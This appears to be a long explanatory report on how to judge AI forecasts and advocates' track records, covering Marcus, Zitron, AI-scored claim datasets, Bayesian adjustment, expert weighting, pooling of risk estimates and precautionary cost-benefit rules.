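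Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence, which few public forecasters do. He rated 17 "high confidence", six medium and two low, and later counted 16 of the 17 as correct. Many of the 17 were safe predictions, however. In nine, he predicted that something would "continue", such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or OpenAI's habit of showing off products long before release. In another, he predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. Someone who gave each of the 17 a 95% chance would have expected about 16 to come true. The *State of AI Report* also did best when it predicted no change.

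Some of the 17 did contradict what other well-known people were saying. Marcus was right to reject Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, and he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars over such dates. Marcus also predicted that AI agents would be "endlessly hyped" but far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, largely agrees. He describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website, and he found nothing as good as the coding agents for other kinds of work. Newport had interviewed Marcus, so his verdict isn't fully independent. Programming, where agents did succeed, is too large an industry to count as a very narrow use.

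One of the medium-confidence predictions was that valuations of the major AI companies could start to fall in 2025. Instead, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion that October.

Marcus predicted that household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, and that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. *AI 2027* now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, Marcus will probably be wrong about AGI, so a year from now it should be much clearer which view of AI's abilities was better.

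### 2,218 claims scored by AI

Marcus and his critics had chosen which predictions to grade. Dave Goldblatt tried to avoid this by collecting everything. In March 2026 he published the repository *marcus-claims-dataset* on GitHub, a site for sharing code. He had used AI models to extract 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts in Marcus's newsletter since May 2022, and to judge each on the evidence available on 2 March. Writing as davegoldblatt, he reports in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* that Marcus was right more often than wrong where the evidence could be checked, and did best when pointing out specific technical faults.

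The results for two subjects differ greatly, according to figures Goldblatt gave in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. The models judged 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations to be supported, and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble to be contradicted. The other 43% of the hallucination claims were not necessarily wrong, since the models could also call a claim mixed. Goldblatt said the evidence went most strongly against claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus made more of these claims as the contradictions accumulated.

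Goldblatt called Marcus's overall accuracy a distraction. Many of the claims describe the present or are too obvious to test foresight. For example, the models marked as supported a claim, about an AI-generated picture, that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. If a writer got 90% of 2,000 statements about the present right but only 40% of 200 forecasts, the combined score would be 85%, which would hide the poor forecasting record. The 63 bubble claims are under 3% of Goldblatt's dataset, so overall accuracy would hardly change if all of them were wrong.

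Using AI models as judges adds other problems. Claude, which did the main scoring, recorded its verdicts without reasons or sources, and Goldblatt agreed with a reader who said that nobody could audit them. As a cross-check, he used ChatGPT to compare the claims with AI companies' own documents, but companies seldom publicly confirm their critics' complaints. Marcus also criticises Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the two models, and this could bias the verdicts in either direction. When five leading models judged 997 other real-world claims on a five-point scale from true to false, all five agreed on only 37%, and they disagreed most about claims in the middle of the scale. The two models' agreement on clear-cut subjects, such as security flaws, is therefore more informative than any single verdict on a disputed claim.

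Verdicts from March 2026 are also out of date. Since then, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which weakens the claims that AI progress has hit a wall. AI shares have fallen sharply, which supports the claims that AI is a financial bubble.

### Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron

Dan Luu, who had graded Kurzweil and other futurists harshly, assessed Zitron's predictions in 2026. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* calls him the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu has seen. The idea came from a Reddit post mocking Zitron's failed predictions in a forum for AI enthusiasts, so Luu suspected that its author might have picked the worst ones. To get a fairer sample, Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions without favouring successes or failures, checked the original posts, and dropped any predictions that ChatGPT had misread or that nobody could test. Luu concluded that Zitron had been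 "wrong on roughly everything" that had come due.

Google aimed for its Gemini chatbot to have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called this target "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as the person responsible. Gemini reached 750 million users. Zitron had also said that Google no longer knew how to grow and was desperately pushing AI into all its products. Luu points out that these two claims conflict, because a company willing to put Gemini everywhere could have reached almost any number of users.

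The target was for the number of users, not how much they gained from Gemini or paid for it. Zitron said the number itself was absurd. He could have argued instead that 500 million people might use Gemini without making Google any money.

Zitron's language implied near-certainty, which Luu would put at 99.9999% or higher for some predictions. Being wrong at 99.9999% gives a logarithmic score of 13.8 (higher is worse), compared with 3.8 for the superforecasters' miss on the mathematical olympiad. Luu's estimate may be too high, because Zitron gave no numbers and some of his rhetoric, such as saying that an executive should be fired, may be meant mostly to entertain. But readers who took Zitron literally would have been badly misled.

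In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft had also run out of ways to grow. Meta's revenue then rose by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew by 15% or more in both periods. Zitron based his claim about Meta on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users. Luu considers that estimate an outlier, and Zitron did not check it against Meta's revenue.

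Luu left out some predictions that looked easy to criticise. The Reddit post had counted Zitron's prediction about OpenAI as a failure because the company did not collapse within 12 to 24 months. But Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't count this as a success either, because OpenAI already expected its costs to exceed its revenue and so was almost certain to need more money. Including near-certain predictions can make any average meaningless. If a forecaster is completely sure of one thing and wrong, but adds 50 near-certainties that come true, the average Brier score falls from 1 to about 0.02.

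Luu also excluded false statements about the present, such as Zitron's claim in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu could not score open-ended predictions, and Zitron has made more of them over time. In one post he wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his prediction.

Luu's review is openly hostile, and Luu expects it to contain several errors. It is one person's reading of a list made by ChatGPT, so it can't give a reliable percentage for Zitron's predictions overall. Its main examples don't depend on strict grading, though. One compares 750 million with 500 million, which leaves no room for interpretation, unlike Kurzweil's prediction that cables would disappear.

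Zitron has said that people dislike his work because its thoroughness frustrates those whose own work isn't thorough. He also thinks they object to his showing emotion and coming from outside established journalism and finance. His work contains many figures, not all of them reliable. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion, a result Zitron thought suspicious. Lee found that it skipped part of February, counted ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. Correcting those errors removed the discrepancy.

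Zitron's defenders often say he is only early, which could be true of his prediction of a financial crash but not of his claims that models had stopped improving. He based one of those claims on the idea that companies had reduced hallucinations as far as they could. Companies later found ways around many of these errors, for instance by having coding agents run the code they wrote and fix it until the tests passed.

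### Capability, use and profit

A capability forecast predicts what an AI system will be able to do, such as pass a test or write a working program. A business forecast predicts how many people will use it, what they will pay and whether the seller will make a profit. Better technology usually attracts more users, but it does not guarantee a profit.

A company with 100 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $10 a month to serve would earn $12 billion a year before development costs. If it spent $10 billion on new models, roughly what the Claude 5.5 family reportedly cost to develop, it would make a $2 billion profit. If a rival then released an equally good model and the price fell to $15, the company would earn only $6 billion before development costs and lose $4 billion, although its model was as good as before. Faster progress can reduce profits if every company makes it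 at the same time and has to keep paying for new models.

In 2023, Marcus predicted that companies using similar methods and data would produce similar models, cut their prices and struggle to make money. This prediction has held up better than his views on deep learning. Chinese companies did come close to matching the best American models, which Aschenbrenner had not expected. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributes partly to subsidies from Musk. However, both companies' sales grew much faster than the sceptics expected.

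Forecasting when investors would lose confidence was harder. Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and he admits that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. An investor who sold too early because of such a warning could have missed gains even if prices later fell. A share that rises from $100 to $300 after the warning and then halves is still worth $150, which is $50 more than an investor who sold at $100 received.

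AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Marcus (2026) reports in *Game over, man* that by 13 November, Nvidia's shares had lost 29% in six months, Oracle's 35% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. Oracle was down about 61% since September 2025, when he had called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". That was a good call about Oracle, but he had also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak for the whole industry, and the leading AI companies' valuations rose much higher in 2026. Even after the fall, he thought Anthropic might go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, three times OpenAI's valuation in October 2025.

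Marcus blames the fall on weak profits, but also on a sudden change of leadership at Nvidia and the results of the American midterm elections. He argues that the change at Nvidia was so damaging because the company had been financing many of its customers. That is plausible, but if Nvidia's troubles started the fall, the fall is weaker evidence for his theory than if investors had simply given up waiting for profits.

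Zitron's larger prediction, that OpenAI is doomed and its collapse will drag down major technology companies, is still unresolved. The fall in share prices makes it more plausible than it was a year ago, but his predictions about Gemini and Meta's growth have already failed.

The sceptics' mistakes about AI's abilities were the opposite of most of the enthusiasts'. Kurzweil, Musk and, on some measures, *AI 2027* predicted too much too soon, while Marcus and Zitron expected progress to slow or stop. On business, the sceptics predicted dramatic change and, like the enthusiasts, predicted it too early. Revenue is an exception, because even AI Digest's enthusiasts underestimated it. Zitron called OpenAI's own revenue forecast so egregious that stating it should perhaps be a financial crime, but according to Luu, OpenAI has met the forecast so far.

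Both camps include people who sound certain and people who indicate how confident they are. Zitron sounds as certain as Musk, while Marcus sorts his predictions by confidence and Kokotajlo publishes median dates. The security researcher Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes, thinks audiences reward writers for strong views that leave no room for doubt, until those views become a personal brand that the writers can no longer change. This pressure affects anyone who needs an audience, whether they are promoting AI, attacking it or selling economic forecasts.

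Luu points out that the financial forecasts could still come true without changing what AI can do. If OpenAI and Anthropic went bankrupt, other companies could buy their models, and anyone could keep using the open models already released. When the internet bubble burst in 2000, investors lost fortunes and many companies closed, but people kept using the internet.

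## How to weight a forecast from an advocate

Anyone planning for AI in late 2026 will hear from Amodei, Kokotajlo and Marcus, who all have a stake in being right. The records of earlier advocates suggest adjusting forecasts from such people rather than ignoring them. A few simple calculations show roughly how much to adjust.

### Would the speaker have said it anyway?

By Bayes' theorem, a statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if the claim were false. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures this, is the chance that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the chance if the claim were false. The listener multiplies their previous odds on the claim by this ratio to get their new odds.

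Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's household robot will be on sale by 2030, and then hears someone say that it will be. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Speaker | Chance of saying so if true | Chance of saying so if false | Likelihood ratio | Minister's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the company | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Independent engineer | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 47% |
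| Head of a rival company | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |

The company head's promise barely changes the minister's estimate of the chance that the robot will be on time, because the minister would have heard the same promise if it were going to be late. Four more company heads with the same incentives would raise the probability only to 25%, and by less if they were repeating one another. But on these figures, the company head is twice as likely to admit that the robot will be late if it really will be, so that admission would lower the minister's probability from 20% to 11%. Similarly, Hackett's admission that Ford had been too optimistic about self-driving cars was more informative than his predecessor's promise.

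A speaker's interest isn't always obvious. A new chief executive may gain by criticising the last one's plans. The head of an AI company who warns that AI is dangerous seems to be speaking against their own interest, but the warning also makes the product look powerful, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than the company itself.

A speaker's habits help in estimating the ratio. Musk made the same promise about self-driving year after year, so a listener would have learned almost nothing from hearing it again. Hassabis's statement that his team would solve a Millennium Prize problem within 18 months was much less routine. If he was three times as likely to say this when his team was close as when it wasn't, someone who had put the chance that it was close at 10% should have raised it to 25%.

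This applies to claims made without evidence. If an advocate also provides data, the listener can check it directly, but should ask what the advocate left out. A company that runs 20 independent tests of a useless product, each with a 5% chance of a misleadingly good result, has a 64% chance of getting at least one good result it can publish.

### Correcting a known lean

When many of a group's forecasts have come due, a reader can measure its bias without guessing at motives. Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, regularly asks hundreds of political scientists to estimate the probability of events such as deadly violence over an election result. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked the forecasts for 69 events that would be bad for democracy. The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45%, and 22% of them happened.

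The experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Specialists in American politics did best, but they too overestimated the chance of bad events, by almost 20 percentage points. Strong views could explain these results, but so could a tendency to expect too much change of any kind, which Tetlock's experts had, because all 69 events were changes for the worse.

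The correction should depend on how high the forecast is, so subtracting the average error from every forecast would be a mistake. Only one of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than 50% happened, but 13 of the 16 given more than 75% did. To account for this, Little fitted a curve to the past forecasts and outcomes. The curve lowers a median forecast of 70% to 41% and one of 50% to 14%, but barely changes forecasts near 100%. The table gives Brier scores.

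| | Individual experts | Median of all experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| After adjustment | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Together, adjusting and pooling halved the error. The gain would probably be smaller on new events, because the curve was fitted to the same events it was scored on.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) applies the method to a survey from July 2026. The experts' adjusted forecast was a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede that year, close to the 17% on Metaculus. The experts also predicted what would happen after such a refusal. Bright Line Watch thought these predictions were probably too pessimistic as well, but had no earlier predictions of that kind to correct them with, a problem that also applies to forecasts of AGI or human extinction.

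A correction that works for one kind of forecast may not work for another, even when the same people make both. According to *Improving Analysts' Negative Earnings Forecasts*, stock analysts are far too optimistic when they forecast that a company will lose money, but not when they forecast a profit. Adjusting their loss forecasts to predict slightly larger losses made those forecasts more accurate.

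When a company forecasts a date, a reader can compare how long its past promises took with how long it said they would take. The comparison has to include promises it hasn't yet kept. Suppose a company made five promises, each due in two years. It kept two after four years, and three are still unmet after eight. Judging by the kept promises alone, its projects take twice as long as it says, but the typical promise has already taken at least four times as long.

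### Weighting forecasters by their scores

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, a method for giving experts different weights. Officials used it for more than 20 years to help manage a volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Alongside the questions that matter, experts answer about ten *calibration questions* from their own field. They don't know the answers to these, but the organisers do or will soon. For each calibration question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.

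Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain how the answers become weights. A calibration score measures how plausible an expert's misses would be if the stated ranges were right. Roughly, an expert whose ranges miss two answers out of ten gets 0.26, because a perfectly calibrated expert would miss two or more 26% of the time. An expert who misses five gets 0.0016. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

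Many experts do badly on this test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report that only 133 of 516 experts had calibration scores above 5%, although most panels included at least one who did. To check whether luck explained the differences between experts, they randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. The real panels' average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* likewise finds that people with a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts tend to stay accurate.

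Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the weights on calibration questions not used to set them. The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of 49 studies. Its ranges were narrower but slightly less well calibrated. Much of the improvement in point forecasts came from combining the experts' full ranges, even with equal weights. A plain average of their middle estimates had 1.65 times the error of the weighted combination and 1.46 times the error of an equally weighted combination of their full ranges. It is therefore worth asking advocates for ranges even if nobody scores them.

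The weights can also depend heavily on which calibration questions are used. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from zero to 100%.

For AI, the main difficulty is finding calibration questions that resemble the question being forecast. A government could score forecasters on their predictions of next year's test results or company revenue, then use those scores to weight similar forecasts. But in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so weighting forecasters by accuracy would hardly have changed the estimated risk of extinction. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how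 much weight to give AI experts and superforecasters on AGI.

### How many resolved questions are enough?

If Δ is the average difference between two forecasters' Brier scores and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference from question to question, then the number of questions needed is roughly

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / Δ)²

Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability and another is always 15 percentage points too high or too low. Their Brier scores will differ by an average of 0.15², or 0.0225, per question. On a typical mix of questions, the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.123, so it takes about 230 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them.

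| Second forecaster's error | Average Brier gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.010 | about 530 |
| 15 points | 0.0225 | about 230 |
| 20 points | 0.040 | about 130 |

Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the better forecaster's lead was statistically significant less than half the time. A comparison based on AI questions would need more of them, because one improvement in the technology can settle many at once.

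Picking the winner of a large contest is even less reliable. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated 300 forecasters answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate forecaster. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate ones beat them by luck. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect. Someone who became famous for the single best forecast of AI progress may similarly have been one of many reasonably good forecasters.

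Gross overconfidence shows up much faster. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 90% sure of each of three unrelated events has only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong about all three. A short record can therefore justify distrusting a forecaster's certainty, but it can't rank two careful forecasters.

### Combining 20% and 0.12%

In the 2023 project on AI risk, the concerned group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The plain average is about 10%. Another common method converts each probability to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root:

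√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

These odds correspond to a probability of about 1.7%, a sixth of the plain average. This method is called the *geometric mean of odds*. The table shows the results when the groups get unequal weights.

| Weight on the concerned group | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 12.0% | 2.9% |
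| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

Moving from equal weights to 60:40 changes the plain average by a fifth, whereas switching to the geometric mean divides it by six. A decision-maker would have to give the concerned group 85% of the weight to get 10% from the geometric mean. The choice of method therefore matters more than whether advocates get 40% or 60% of the weight, but people often choose a method without discussing it.

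The plain average and the geometric mean suit different beliefs about why the groups disagree. If only one group understands AI correctly, and each is equally likely to be that group, the probability of catastrophe is the plain average of their forecasts. If both are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is more sensible. The organisers found that the two groups differed in their whole view of how the world changes, which favours the plain average. But the case for it isn't conclusive, because both groups could be wrong.

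The methods are also vulnerable to different exaggerations. If the concerned group raised its figure from 20% to 60% to attract attention, the plain average would triple to 30%, while the geometric mean of the odds would rise to about 4%. If the sceptics lowered theirs from 0.12% to 0.0001%, the plain average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. A single forecast of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. With many forecasters, the median limits the effect of both kinds of exaggeration.

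Averaging dates can produce a forecast that nobody believes. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Similarly, if one forecaster expects AGI between 2027 and 2030 and another between 2060 and 2100, the averaged range runs from about 2043 to 2065, mostly years that both think unlikely. Combining the full distributions instead keeps both the early and late possibilities.

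### Deciding without settling who is right

A precaution is worth taking when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. If *p* is the probability of the loss, *L* its size, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes and *C* the cost, the rule is to act when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

If an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, a $500 million precaution that reduces its probability by a tenth is worth taking when the initial probability is above 0.5%.

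| Cost | Minimum probability | At 0.12% | At 1.7% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.05% | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| $500 million | 0.5% | Don't | Act | Act | Act |
| $5 billion | 5% | Don't | Don't | Act | Act |
| $50 billion | 50% | Don't | Don't | Don't | Don't |

The sceptics and the concerned group should agree on whether to take the cheapest and the most expensive precautions, despite their very different estimates. The choice of pooling method affects only the decision about the $5 billion precaution, which is also where it makes most sense to pay for better evidence before deciding.

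The same approach works for AI timelines. Suppose a government needs three years to set up a team that can test AI models for dangerous abilities. Starting now rather than next year costs an extra $20 million, and lacking the team for a year after such abilities arrive would cost $2 billion. The government should start now if there is more than about a 1% chance that they will arrive within four years. Someone whose median date is 2050 could easily think the chance is that high, so the government doesn't have to decide whether the people who say 2028 are right.

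The rule works less well when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss were $1 quadrillion instead of $1 trillion, even the sceptics' 0.12% would justify the $50 billion precaution. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, this kind of argument can justify almost any precautionary spending. They also point out that precautions do harm, including by preventing research and creating rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A decision-maker should count these harms and ask whether another precaution would reduce the risk more for the same money.

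Advocates can also exaggerate *r*, the effectiveness of the policy they want, and people check *r* much less often than *p*. If the $500 million precaution removed a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the probability of disaster would have to exceed 50% to justify the expense.

### RAND's advice

In a 2026 study for RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before anyone sells it, while help for workers can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs. Governments would still have to prepare that help in advance, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years.

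They also want governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. These triggers include AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. But they don't want triggers to set off policies automatically, because a milestone's significance depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Governments could then make the same excuses that Tetlock heard from his experts. A government could reduce that risk by naming an official who must publicly explain, within a month of a trigger, what will change or why nothing will.

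Planners who use scenarios still need probabilities, because a planner with ten plausible scenarios and a budget to prepare for only three has to choose among them. Vivid scenarios can also make unlikely events seem likely, as they did for Tetlock's foxes.

RAND's other main recommendation is that forecasting bodies should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and spread among universities, charities, governments and international partnerships. Its own study falls somewhat short of this, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while people directed, reviewed and fact-checked the work. RAND disclosed this, and its advice doesn't obviously favour those companies, but policies based on it would affect all three.

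### Does discounting silence the people who know most?

Advocates often know things that neutral forecasters don't. Greenpeace's forecasts for solar panels were closer than the IEA's, and Amodei's forecast for AI-written code was closer than most programmers'. A government that gave advocates' forecasts no weight would have made worse forecasts in both cases.

A biased forecast can be corrected instead of ignored. Bright Line Watch's experts were badly biased toward pessimism on average, but their forecasts were still useful because they were very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A decision-maker can also ask advocates about what they know best, such as test results, costs and their own company's plans, and get forecasts of adoption or regulation from someone else.

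A bigger danger is that advocates will adapt. If a minister is known to halve every company's sales forecast, companies have a reason to double theirs, and an honest company that doesn't will lose out. Corrections based on each forecaster's own record are fairer. Newcomers have no record, so a decision-maker has to start with the average for similar forecasters and adjust as results arrive. Paying for accuracy or penalising misleading forecasts would reduce the incentive to exaggerate, and the fines that American regulators imposed on biased banks suggest penalties can work.

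### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate, became a target for the whole industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Optimistic AI forecasts may similarly attract the money and researchers that make them come true. In that case, an advocate's influence is a reason to give the forecast more weight, although it isn't evidence that the outcome is desirable. But influence has limits. Self-driving software did not become safe just because many of the world's largest carmakers were confident enough to promise the cars by about 2021.

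A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. If campaigners persuade governments to regulate AI and no disaster follows, critics will say the campaigners were wrong, and the campaigners will say the rules worked. Conditional forecasts make this easier to judge. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of disaster at 20% without new rules and 10% with them, and thinks the rules have an even chance of passing. The overall forecast is 15%, but a legislator deciding how to vote needs the two separate figures. The campaigner should also predict the rules' earlier effects, such as how many dangerous models companies would release, so that people can check the forecast without waiting for a disaster.

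Even without any rules, the absence of a disaster would be weak evidence against the campaigner. If someone is equally inclined to trust an estimate of 20% and one of 0.12%, and the period ends safely, their confidence in the higher estimate should fall only to 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9988) ≈ 0.44

### AI systems as a neutral baseline

AI systems now forecast about as well as professional human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which was not statistically significant. On a yes-or-no question, that lead is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 1% more probability, for example 50.6% instead of 50%. A year earlier, the lead had been 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals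 still beat every AI system in the 2026 contest.

An AI system has no salary or reputation to protect and can answer hundreds of questions on the same day, so it's possible to collect enough forecasts for a fair comparison. Bosse (2026), of the forecasting company FutureSearch, tested AI agents on 1,417 questions about past events, using a fixed set of documents so that they couldn't look up the answers. The test could detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004.

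But AI systems aren't fully neutral. Companies with a large stake in AI build the underlying models and train them on text that includes the arguments of enthusiasts and sceptics. The systems also disagree with one another. Bright Line Watch asked three leading systems about 38 possible threats to American democracy in 2027 and 2028. FutureSearch's gave an average probability of 42%, Mantic's 34% and Preseen's 31%. They differed partly because they used different base rates. To estimate how likely the government was to prosecute its opponents, for example, a system could start from the decades since Watergate or from the previous two years.

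A decision-maker could ask AI systems from several companies for a forecast before hearing from an advocate, then ask the advocate to explain any large difference. They could also check for bias by asking each system about its maker's products and those of rivals. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the systems' reasoning next to their numbers, so readers can see which assumptions led to different forecasts. Comparing an advocate's forecast with the systems' would work well for next year's revenue or test scores. For AGI or extinction, AI systems have no more of a track record than anyone else, so their answers should count as one more opinion.
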